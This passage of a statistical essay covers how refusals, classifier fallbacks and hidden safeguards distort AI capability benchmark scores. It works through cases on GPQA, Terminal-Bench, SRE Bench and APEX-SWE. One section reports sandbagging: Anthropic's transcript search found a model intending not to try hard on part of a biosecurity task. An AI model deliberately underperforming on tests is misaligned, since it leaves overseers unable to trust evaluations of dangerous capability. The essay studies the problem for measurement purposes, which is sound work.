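|---|---|---|---|
| Fable worked alone | 101 | 23 (22.8%) | 24 (23.8%) |
| Diverted to Opus | 49 | 10 (20.4%) | 12 (24.5%) |
| All | 150 | 33 (22.0%) | 36 (24.0%) |

On this reading, the 17.6% is the inconsistent figure and should be 20.4%. The counts are a reconstruction, but they fit the other published figures better than a 15% refusal rate does. Fable trails GPT-5.5 by only three tasks, which is too few to say that either model is better.

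### GPQA Diamond: 93% or 56%

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that experts can usually answer and most other people can't. Anthropic reports 94.1% for Mythos, averaged over five trials. Vals AI reports 93.18% for Fable with the fallback. When refusals count as failures, Fable's score drops to 55.56% and its rank drops from second to 94th.

If Fable was as accurate on the questions it answered as Mythos was overall, then

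(1 − *r*) × 94.1% = 55.56%,

which gives a refusal rate of 41.0%, or about 81 questions.

The two Vals AI scores also put bounds on the refusal rate without that assumption. Fable answered 110 questions correctly without the fallback, so it can't have refused more than 88, or 44.4%. The fallback raised the number correct to 184.5 (a fraction because it is an average over more than one run). The extra 74.5 correct answers all came from refused questions, so the refusal rate was at least 37.6%. The estimate of 41% is near the middle of this narrow range.

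Vals AI reports refusal rates by topic, at nearly 100% for biology and cybersecurity, which makes them harder to compare. Only about a tenth of GPQA Diamond is biology and none of it is cybersecurity, so refusals on those topics can't account for 41% of the questions. Most of the other refused questions were probably chemistry, which Anthropic's classifiers also cover. A rate of 41% is therefore plausible, but Vals AI's figure for biology isn't evidence for or against it.

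Mythos's score provides a check on the missing-at-random assumption. Scoring refusals as zero understates the no-refusal score by about 38 points. Leaving them out gives an answered-only score between 89% (if Fable refused 74.5 questions) and 100% (if it refused 88), at most 6 points from Mythos's 94.1%. If Mythos and Fable did equally well on the questions Fable answered, Mythos must have got at least 87% of the refused questions right, so those questions were not much harder for Mythos than the others.

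This is an easy test of the assumption, though. When a model gets nearly everything right, the refused questions can't be much easier than the rest, and they would have to be very unusual to be much harder. GPQA is also so easy for current models that Opus 4.8 got about 92% of the refused questions right, so readers can learn almost nothing about refusals from the blended score of 93.18%.

### Terminal-Bench: a gap that could be noise

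Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks in which a model works through a computer's command line. Anthropic ran each task five times, for 445 trials, and gives these results:

| Configuration | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as fallback | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

In 20.9% of Fable's trials, a classifier triggered and Opus 4.8 completed the rest of the task. Suppose that these trials were a random sample and that Opus did as well on them as it does on its own. The expected score would be

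0.791 × 88.0% + 0.209 × 82.7% = 86.9%.

Fable's actual score was 2.6 points lower, a difference of about 12 trials out of 445.

If all trials were independent, the standard error of Fable's score would be √(0.843 × 0.157 / 445), or 1.7 points. The prediction is uncertain too, because it uses the measured scores of Mythos and Opus. Combining the two uncertainties gives the gap a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% interval from −1.6 to 6.8 points, so the gap could easily be noise.

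That calculation may overstate the noise. All three configurations attempted the same 89 tasks, and models often get the same result every time they try a task. Variation between tasks then cancels out of the comparison. If it accounts for more than about 60% of the variation in results, the gap would be statistically significant at the 5% level. It may, but the published averages don't show whether it does.

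If a classifier triggers on the same tasks each time, the 93 fallback trials come from roughly 19 tasks, and the effect of the fallback depends heavily on which tasks those are. Repeated runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to safeguards. The benchmark's maintainer ran GPT-5.5 with the same agent program and reasoning setting that Anthropic used and scored 81%, compared with Anthropic's 83%. The 2.6-point gap is not much larger than the difference between those two runs.

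If the gap is real, it says something about the refused tasks. Assume that Fable and Mythos did equally well wherever no classifier triggered. The whole difference of 3.7 points between them then comes from the 20.9% of trials with a fallback, where Fable must have done worse than Mythos by

3.7 / 0.209 = 17.7 points.

Across the whole benchmark, Mythos led Opus by only 5.3 points. The larger deficit on fallback trials, 17.7 points, could mean that the classifiers tend to trigger on tasks where Mythos is especially strong. Anthropic says that Mythos is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing software exploits, which fits that explanation. Taking over a half-finished task may also have made Opus's work harder. But the 95% interval for the 17.7-point deficit runs from about −4 to 39, so its larger size may be due to chance.

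A direct test of the missing-at-random assumption would compare Fable's success rate on unassisted trials with Mythos's rate on all trials, but Anthropic published only the blended scores. These are lower than Mythos's scores on both Terminal-Bench (84.3% versus 88.0%) and GPQA (93.2% versus 94.1%), which supports the earlier use of a blended score as a lower limit for the no-refusal score, although the GPQA difference is well within the margin of error.

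### SRE Bench: three-quarters of the tasks refused

Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes tests of the model with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, in enough detail to separate the tasks that used a fallback from the rest. The fallbacks had the largest effect on SRE Bench, where 195 of the 262 tasks used one. SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The score was 22.90% with the fallbacks and 10.69% when those 195 tasks counted as failures.

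These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks:

| | Tasks | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 alone | 67 | 28 | 41.8% |
| With a fallback | 195 | 32 | 16.4% |
| All | 262 | 60 | 22.9% |

Counting every refusal as zero would give 234 zeros, of which 195 were refusals and only 39 were failed attempts by Fable 5.1. A hurdle model that uses the refusal flag as the hurdle estimates a refusal rate of 74.4% and a success rate of 41.8% on attempted tasks. The success rate has a margin of error of about 12 points either way because Fable 5.1 attempted only 67 tasks.

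The worst-case bounds on the no-refusal score run from 28/262 to (28 + 195)/262, or 10.7% to 85.1%. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a useful contrast, because Vals AI recorded a fallback on only 23 of 267 attempts:

| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 262 | 267 |
| Fallback-assisted | 195 (74.4%) | 23 (8.6%) |
| Score with fallback | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Success without fallback | 28 of 67 (41.8%) | 211 of 244 (86.5%) |
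| Success with fallback | 32 of 195 (16.4%) | 16 of 23 (69.6%) |
| Worst-case bounds | 10.7% to 85.1% | 79.0% to 87.6% |

On Terminal-Bench, the bounds are narrow enough to be useful without any assumption about the refused tasks, but they account only for refusals. Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.1 a score of 91.4% on the same benchmark, which is above the upper bound from Vals AI's runs. The two evaluators ran separate tests, and differences in the agent program or time limits can easily change a score by several points, so bounds calculated from one evaluator's runs apply only to that setup.

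The SRE Bench range is not very useful without further assumptions. If Fable 5.1 would have done at least as well as its fallbacks on the refused tasks, the lower limit rises to 22.9%. If it would have done no better on the refused tasks than on the tasks it attempted, the upper limit falls to 41.8%.

Neither assumption is certain. Opus 5 is a much stronger fallback than Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis found it effectively tied with Fable 5.1 on office work, so it may have been better at some of the refused tasks. The assumption behind the upper limit could also fail, because the classifiers might block some routine maintenance tasks that Fable 5.1 would have found easy.

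Most of Vals AI's other benchmarks changed much less. When assisted tasks counted as failures, Legal Research Bench fell from 55.29% to 54.33%, and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark fell from 6.67% to 5.83%, a difference of one task in 120. An evaluator could reasonably ignore refusals on either of these, but the SRE Bench result depends largely on how refusals are treated.

### Using another model to judge the refused tasks

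The gap on SRE Bench between 41.8% and 16.4% is far too large to be due to chance. The refused tasks may have been harder, or the fallbacks may have been worse at this kind of work. Another model's results on the same tasks could help distinguish these explanations.

Suppose a reference model attempts all 262 tasks. Let *a* be its success rate on the 67 tasks that Fable 5.1 attempted and *c* its rate on the 195 that Fable 5.1 refused. If *c* is well below *a*, the refused tasks are probably harder. Suppose also that Fable 5.1's advantage over the reference model is the same on both sets, measured in odds. The success rate *q* it would have had on the refused tasks then satisfies

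odds(*q*) = odds(*s*) × odds(*c*) / odds(*a*),

where *s* is its success rate on the tasks it attempted. This is the earlier model of ability and difficulty, with the reference model supplying the difficulty. Two invented results lead to very different conclusions:

| Reference model on the 67 attempted tasks | Reference model on the 195 refused tasks | Estimated *q* | Estimated no-refusal score |
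|---|---|---|---|
| 24 solved (36%) | 32 solved (16%) | 20% | 26% |
| 11 solved (16%) | 32 solved (16%) | 42% | 42% |

The refused tasks are much harder than the rest in the first row and no harder in the second. Vals AI's published figures for Fable 5.1 fit either row. One of the fallback models would be a convenient reference, since it has already worked on many of the refused tasks. Running it alone on all 262 tasks would be better than reusing those results, because Fable 5.1 may have completed part of the work before a classifier stopped it.

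GPT-5.5 can fill this role on Agents' Last Exam. According to the reconstructed counts, it passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable completed alone and 24.5% of those diverted to Opus. Using the formula, Fable is estimated to pass 23.5% of the diverted tasks and score 23.0% overall without refusals, almost the same as its 22.8% on the tasks it completed alone. These results show no sign that the classifiers selected harder tasks. But only 49 tasks were diverted, so the difference between GPT-5.5's two pass rates has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the diverted tasks could be moderately harder or easier than the others.

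The reference model has to attempt the refused tasks, so a model whose developer blocks the same subjects would leave the same gaps. The larger risk is that Fable's advantage varies by subject. If Mythos-class models are unusually good at security work, as Anthropic's exploit tests suggest, a weaker reference model would make the estimate of *q* too low and understate the capability that the safeguards exist to contain. Using several reference models from different developers would help show how much the estimate depends on the choice of model, but the error would remain if none of them shares Fable's strengths.

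### When changing the classifiers meets the exclusion restriction

Switching between Fable and Mythos is a good candidate for an exclusion restriction, because it should change whether the model answers but not how well. The weights are the same, and the near-identical scores on SWE-bench and OSWorld suggest that the classifiers have little effect on tasks they don't flag. The evaluator would still have to keep the agent program, reasoning effort and time limits the same. Fallback answers would also have to be recorded as refusals, because otherwise the switch would change which model's answers are scored.

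An evaluator with access to both versions can use Mythos's results on the tasks that Fable refused as the missing scores, and so doesn't need a selection model. Most outside evaluators didn't have access to both, and their best opportunity for a similar comparison may come when a developer retunes the classifiers.

Anthropic suspended access to both models and then restored it. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* says that the re-released Fable had a new cybersecurity classifier, which flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. Mercor, which runs its own benchmarks, had tested Fable in June and repeated the tests after the re-release.

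On its software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, Fable's score fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in "observability" tasks, in which a model uses logs and other records from a running system to find out what went wrong. The other category, integration, involves building and connecting systems. Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents* gives the fallback's own scores:

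| Category | Fable in June | Fable after re-release | Opus 4.8 | Implied share newly passed to Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | 43.3% | 73% |
| Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | 47.3% | 14% |

The last column is the drop in Fable's score divided by its June lead over Opus. For observability, that is 19.34 / 26.37, or 73%. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that the newly diverted tasks were typical of their category and that Opus did as well on them as it does when tested alone.

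Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives a margin of error of 6.2 points for the June score. The drop in observability is too large to be noise, but the 2-point drop in integration and the 14% share it implies could be noise.

Mercor's other benchmark, APEX-Agents, covers professional services work and is a useful control. Fable scored 43.6% on it in June and 43.3% after the re-release. If the weights or the test setup had changed much, this score would probably have moved too. However, the re-released model used about 6% fewer tokens per run, so the two versions may have differed in other ways.

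With results for each task, this change would reveal some of the missing scores. Suppose Fable answered all of 100 observability tasks in June and solved 70. After the change, it answers only 27 and solves 22. If it solved the same 22 in June, it also solved 48 of the 73 tasks that the new classifier blocks. Its success rate is then 81% on the tasks it still answers and 66% on the blocked ones, so the blocked tasks are harder on average. The evaluator learns this from the June scores without assuming a normal distribution or estimating a correlation.

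The method works only for tasks that one setting blocks and the other allows. The model's ability on tasks that both settings block remains unknown, and those tasks may be the most dangerous. The classifier must also do nothing except block requests, a requirement called the exclusion restriction. An early version of Fable's safeguard for language-model development altered the model's abilities as it ran, which would violate this requirement.

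Anthropic's access programs could provide another comparison. Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers a version of Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. An evaluator with this version and the ordinary one could run every science question on both, so random assignment would be unnecessary. The results would show how Fable does on the biology and chemistry questions it normally refuses, but not on the cybersecurity tasks.

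Comparing successive versions is much less useful. Fable 5.1 is a new model, and its fallback can be Opus 5 as well as Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also has nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5, though Anthropic relaxed a rule on vulnerabilities in source code. Even a single version's score can change over time. Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5 at 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in June and at 55.5% in September, without saying why. An evaluator using a classifier change as an exclusion restriction therefore needs to record the date of each run, the active fallback and the requests that fallback answered.

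## Refusals that are partial, late or hidden

The likelihood with a refusal flag puts every task into one of three branches: refused, attempted with a score of zero, or attempted with a score above zero. This works if an AI model either declines at the start or makes a full attempt. But a model can deliver only part of what the user requested, a filter can stop it partway through, and a safeguard can weaken its answers without notice.

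### Partial answers

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the 3,200 responses by what they delivered. The models complied fully in 17% of responses and partially in 4%, so partial answers made up about a fifth of the responses that delivered any of the requested material.

In a graded test, a partial answer usually lands in the third branch. There μ should depend only on the model's ability and the task's difficulty, but the score of a partial answer also depends on how much the model held back. Suppose a model would average 0.50 on any topic if it tried fully. It attempts 20 cybersecurity tasks, but on 14 of them it leaves out the sensitive steps and averages 0.25. Its cybersecurity average is then

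(6 × 0.50 + 14 × 0.25) / 20 = 0.325.

From a regression, we would conclude that cybersecurity tasks are harder. We would get no warning from the estimated refusal rate, because the model refused none of the 20.

If partial answers have their own flag, an analyst can treat each of their scores as a minimum, as the card-game study did when a loss card ended a round early. The contribution to the likelihood becomes

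(1 − *r*) Φ((μ − *y*)/σ),

where the second factor is the probability that the hidden value is at least *y*. The loss cards fell at random, however, while a model decides what to leave out. The formula would give a biased answer if the model held back most on the tasks it could do best.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as partial. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a response as compliance if it opens with a disclaimer and then provides everything the user asked for. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) classifies answers like "I do not endorse but I suppose you could" as partial refusals. Li and colleagues judge a response only by the help it provides, because responses sometimes open with a refusal and then answer anyway, or promise an answer and then don't give one. Their rule suits capability evaluations best, since a disclaimer doesn't make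 the work that follows any worse.

Some responses decline the request but supply safer material instead. A grader with a rubric might give that material a few points, which would turn a refusal into a low positive score. These responses are also harder to label. When Li and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.5, with human labels, Cohen's kappa was 0.857 for whether the response complied but only 0.605 for whether a refusal included substantive alternative help. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

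### Where two judges disagree

In a May 2026 audit, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used two judges from different model families to label more than 7 million responses from 21 open-weight models. Each judge had to choose between refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. The table shows how closely they agreed:

| | Refusing harmless requests | Complying harmfully with toxic requests |
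|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the judges' rates | 0.990 | 0.356 |
| Rate for Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark, Llama judge | 8.61% | 0.11% |
| Same, Qwen judge | 8.71% | 1.12% |

Agreement (kappa) was 0.847 for refusals of harmless requests. Disagreements about harmful compliance mostly involved responses with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning before the answer.

The contrast probably overstates the problem for capability evaluations. Many of the harmful-compliance rates are close to zero, so a slightly stricter judge can change the order of the models. The judges also had to decide whether an answer was harmful, and they can disagree about that even when they agree that the model attempted the task.

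A bigger concern is that none of the labels is for partial answers. Under the judges' instructions, evasion is a refusal, but a response that "safely corrects a harmful premise" is safe compliance. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol complied when it corrected false claims instead of arguing for them, whereas the persuasion study described earlier counted those responses as declining to write what was requested. Judges can agree closely simply because they received the same instructions.

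One of the researchers also read 50 cases in which the judges disagreed, and sided with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. These numbers add up to 88, but they could total at most 50 if the judges had given different labels in every case. The researcher may have checked only whether each response was safe or unsafe, which puts refusals and safe compliance in the same category. If so, the check provides little evidence about how well either judge tells refusals from attempts.

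### Refusals after work has begun

LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Fable 5.1 in 10,552 runs when the model came out in September 2026. On LatchBio's biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost instantly, which suggests that a filter blocked the incoming request. On its other benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. Before these late refusals, the model had produced a median of about 1,900 output tokens and executed a median of four commands, and in 40% of these runs it had already opened a data file.

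Late refusals invalidate the first branch of the likelihood and the factor (1 − *r*) in the other two, because a single *r* assumes that refusal is decided before the attempt begins. If a filter can act at any step, the refusal rate also depends on how long the attempt lasts. With a 3% chance of refusal at each step, and nothing else to end the run, a filter would stop 26% of 10-step tasks and 70% of 40-step tasks. LatchBio reports that Fable 5.1 refused all of its long-horizon tasks, which fits this pattern, though those tasks may also have involved more sensitive material.

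A *time-to-event* model can handle this better. It treats success, failure and refusal as competing endings, each with its own chance of happening at every step. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) sets out a model of this kind for AI agents. Its endings are approved completion, safe stopping and actions outside the agent's permitted scope, and an analyst can replace the last with failure. An attempt refused at step 5 contributes the probability of reaching step 5 times the probability of refusal at that step. An attempt still running at the step limit contributes the probability of getting through every step without ending, so the model doesn't count it as a failure.

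If the chances stay constant, let *d* be the chance of refusal at each step and *e* the chance that the attempt ends at that step for any reason. The share of attempts refused within *K* steps is

(*d* / *e*)[1 − (1 − *e*)^*K*].

Suppose that at each step an agent has a 4% chance of succeeding, a 3% chance of failing and a 3% chance of being refused, with a limit of 20 steps. The second column shows the same agent with refusals switched off:

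| Outcome after 20 steps | With refusals | Without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 35.1% | 43.8% |
| Failure | 26.4% | 32.8% |
| Refusal | 26.4% | None |
| Still running | 12.2% | 23.4% |

A hurdle model on the refusal flag would divide the 35.1% by the 73.6% of attempts without a refusal and estimate a success rate of 47.7%, but the agent's no-refusal score is only 43.8%. The estimate is too high even though the filter in this example does not depend on ability, because slow attempts have more chances to be refused and the attempts without a refusal tend to be quick.

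The refusal rate is also misleading. A more capable agent, with a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, would be refused in only 18% of attempts under the same filter, because it would often finish the task before a refusal occurred. An evaluator comparing the two agents might wrongly conclude that the filter was less strict for the more capable one.

An analyst fits such a model by giving each step of each attempt its own row, marking whether the attempt continued, succeeded, failed or met a refusal at that step, and running a regression with those four outcomes. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) fits a simpler version to 84,540 runs of a 20-step game. At each step, an agent could take a small reward and end the game or wait for a larger one. The regression gives each step its own baseline chance that the game ends there and adds effects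 for the experimental conditions. These chances can therefore be estimated for AI agents when the logs are complete. But the game could end early in only one way and needed no skill, so it doesn't test whether the method can distinguish refusal from failure.

The "without refusals" column assumes that switching off the filter leaves the chances of success and failure unchanged, and this assumption is the model's main weakness. A filter that looks for working attack code might act just as an agent is about to succeed. The refused attempts would then have been the most promising ones, and the score without refusals would be higher than 43.8%. Evaluators can't rule this out from the logs, for the same reason that they can't confirm from them that scores are missing at random.

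Most published evaluations also lack the necessary records. Bouke found that only 26 of 102 agent-safety evaluations treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, while 79 counted running out of budget as failure. A review form in *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for long agent tasks, comes closer to what is needed. It has separate fields for completion, refusal and technical failure, and an "indeterminate" outcome for runs that could not reach a conclusion. An evaluator would still need to add the step at which each run ended.

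LatchBio's results suggest combining a hurdle model for refusals of the initial request with a time-to-event model for everything after it. The estimates would still apply to only one setup, because refusal rates depend on the agent program. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with one program and 16.8% with another. With Claude Opus 5, the second program generally drew more refusals than the first, so an analyst can't correct for the program with the same adjustment for every model.

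Fallbacks make late refusals harder to score. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the fallback model continues from the unfinished text if the response streams in as the original model writes it, and otherwise starts without that text. Two evaluators could therefore see the same refusal at the same point and record different combined scores.

### Safeguards that lower scores without a flag

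The first version of Fable 5's safeguard for frontier AI development left no flag. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, according to the system card, the intervention would limit the model's effectiveness on such requests and would not be visible to the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected strongly, and the day after the release Anthropic announced that flagged requests would instead go visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

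Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could ship quickly and target requests more narrowly (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). This creates a conflict for evaluation, because the flag that lets testers separate refusals from failures also lets attackers see when the safeguard has triggered.

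Someone testing the affected skills could not rely on the 0.03% figure. Anthropic says the safeguard targets work such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training systems and AI chips, so a benchmark made up of such tasks could have triggered it on most of them.

Hidden weakening breaks the second and third branches together, because the affected tasks look like ordinary attempts. If a safeguard lowers the hidden value by δ on a share π of the tasks, the average hidden value becomes

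μ − πδ.

A Tobit regression would report this lower average as the model's ability. An average of 0.40 could come from a model using its full ability, or from one that would average 0.50 but loses 0.20 by holding back on half of the tasks. Adding tasks would not distinguish the two.

Worst-case bounds also fail. If the log contains no refusals, the lower and upper limits are equal, so an evaluator would report a single number as certain even though it is too low.

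### Deliberate underperformance

In *sandbagging*, a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, for example to avoid the restrictions that a high score might bring. Like a hidden safeguard, sandbagging leaves no flag, and the score is often above zero. Anthropic looked for it in 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, rated each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and a researcher read the nine that were rated above a low threshold.

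In two of the nine cases, the model's reasoning showed that it intended not to try very hard at part of a biosecurity task, for safety reasons, though it was not clear that the outputs were any worse than usual. In six others, the model considered refusing but decided to do the work. The ninth was harmless, since the model had only decided against gaming a benchmark. Anthropic found no concerning sandbagging by the final Mythos 5 and thought the behavior was unlikely to have had much effect on its conclusions.

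The first eight transcripts all came from the helpful-only version, so even a no-refusal score measured with that version may reflect some unwillingness. The effect is probably small here, but a regression could not detect it.

The search could also find only cases where the model wrote down its intentions and the grader noticed them. Anthropic describes manually reviewing only the flagged transcripts, which can't show how many cases the grader missed. If someone read 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and found no cases, they could be 95% confident that the grader had missed cases in less than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or at most 24. Even then, a model that held back without mentioning it would look like one that had honestly failed.

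### What mislabeled refusals do to the estimates

Ordinary refusals can also end up in the wrong branch if the flag is wrong. Suppose an AI model refuses 30 of 100 pass/fail tasks and solves 28 of the 70 it attempts. The table compares correct labels with two kinds of mistake:

| | Correct labels | 10 refusals logged as failures | 10 failures logged as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 30% | 20% | 40% |
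| Answered-only score | 28/70 = 40% | 28/80 = 35% | 28/60 = 47% |
| As-deployed score | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Worst-case range for the no-refusal score | 28% to 58% | 28% to 48% | 28% to 68% |

Mislabeling refusals as failures, or failures as refusals, doesn't change the as-deployed score because both count as zero. For dangerous capabilities, missing a refusal is the worse mistake. If the model would have solved 24 of the 30 refused tasks, its no-refusal score would be 52%, which is outside the range in the third column. Logging failures as refusals only makes the range wider than necessary.

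Real labeling errors can be larger than this. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about social values in the Middle East and North Africa and used a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to label refusals. A further check suggested that 36.5% of the 218,901 responses labeled as refusals were not genuine refusals. The errors were uneven, and correcting them reduced one model's apparent gap in refusal rates from 20.5 percentage points to 1.9. In a regression, errors like these could produce a false difference between topics or models.

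### Checking the flags

The refusal codes that providers return are the best starting point, but they are easy to miss. Anthropic returns a refusal as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. In a batch of requests, a refused request is also marked "succeeded". The evaluator has to check the stop reason, a field that records why the response ended. The field for the policy area can be empty, so checking that instead would miss some refusals.

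After a fallback, the service may send later turns in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns have no new refusal marker, but the usage record still shows which model answered. The service recognizes a conversation by its text, so an evaluator who repeats a task within the hour should check that the original model ran.

An agent may also hand part of a task to other agents, and a filter can refuse one of those requests while the main agent carries on. The task then ends normally but with a worse result, and the final stop reason doesn't show the partial refusal. Evaluators should therefore save the stop reason of every request, although these records would still miss refusals that the model writes as ordinary text.

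Two judging models can look for refusals in ordinary text, preferably with a separate label for partial answers. A person should read the responses on which the models disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree, since both models can make the same mistake.

The most useful sample comes from the logged failures, because missed refusals are there. In the 100-task example, someone could simply read all 52. Suppose a larger evaluation has the same proportions, with 10,000 tasks, of which the log shows 2,000 refusals, 2,800 successes and 5,200 failures. A person reads 100 of the failures at random and finds that 19 are really refusals. That implies about 990 missed refusals in total, and the answered-only score rises from 35% to

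2,800 / (10,000 − 2,000 − 988) = 39.9%.

The 95% interval, which reflects only the size of the sample, runs from about 38% to 42%. Reading 100 responses is therefore enough to remove most of the error, as long as the logged refusals are genuine and the reader can recognize the missed ones. A reader can't recognize an answer that a hidden safeguard has weakened, so an evaluator needs to run the same tasks on a version of the model without the safeguard.
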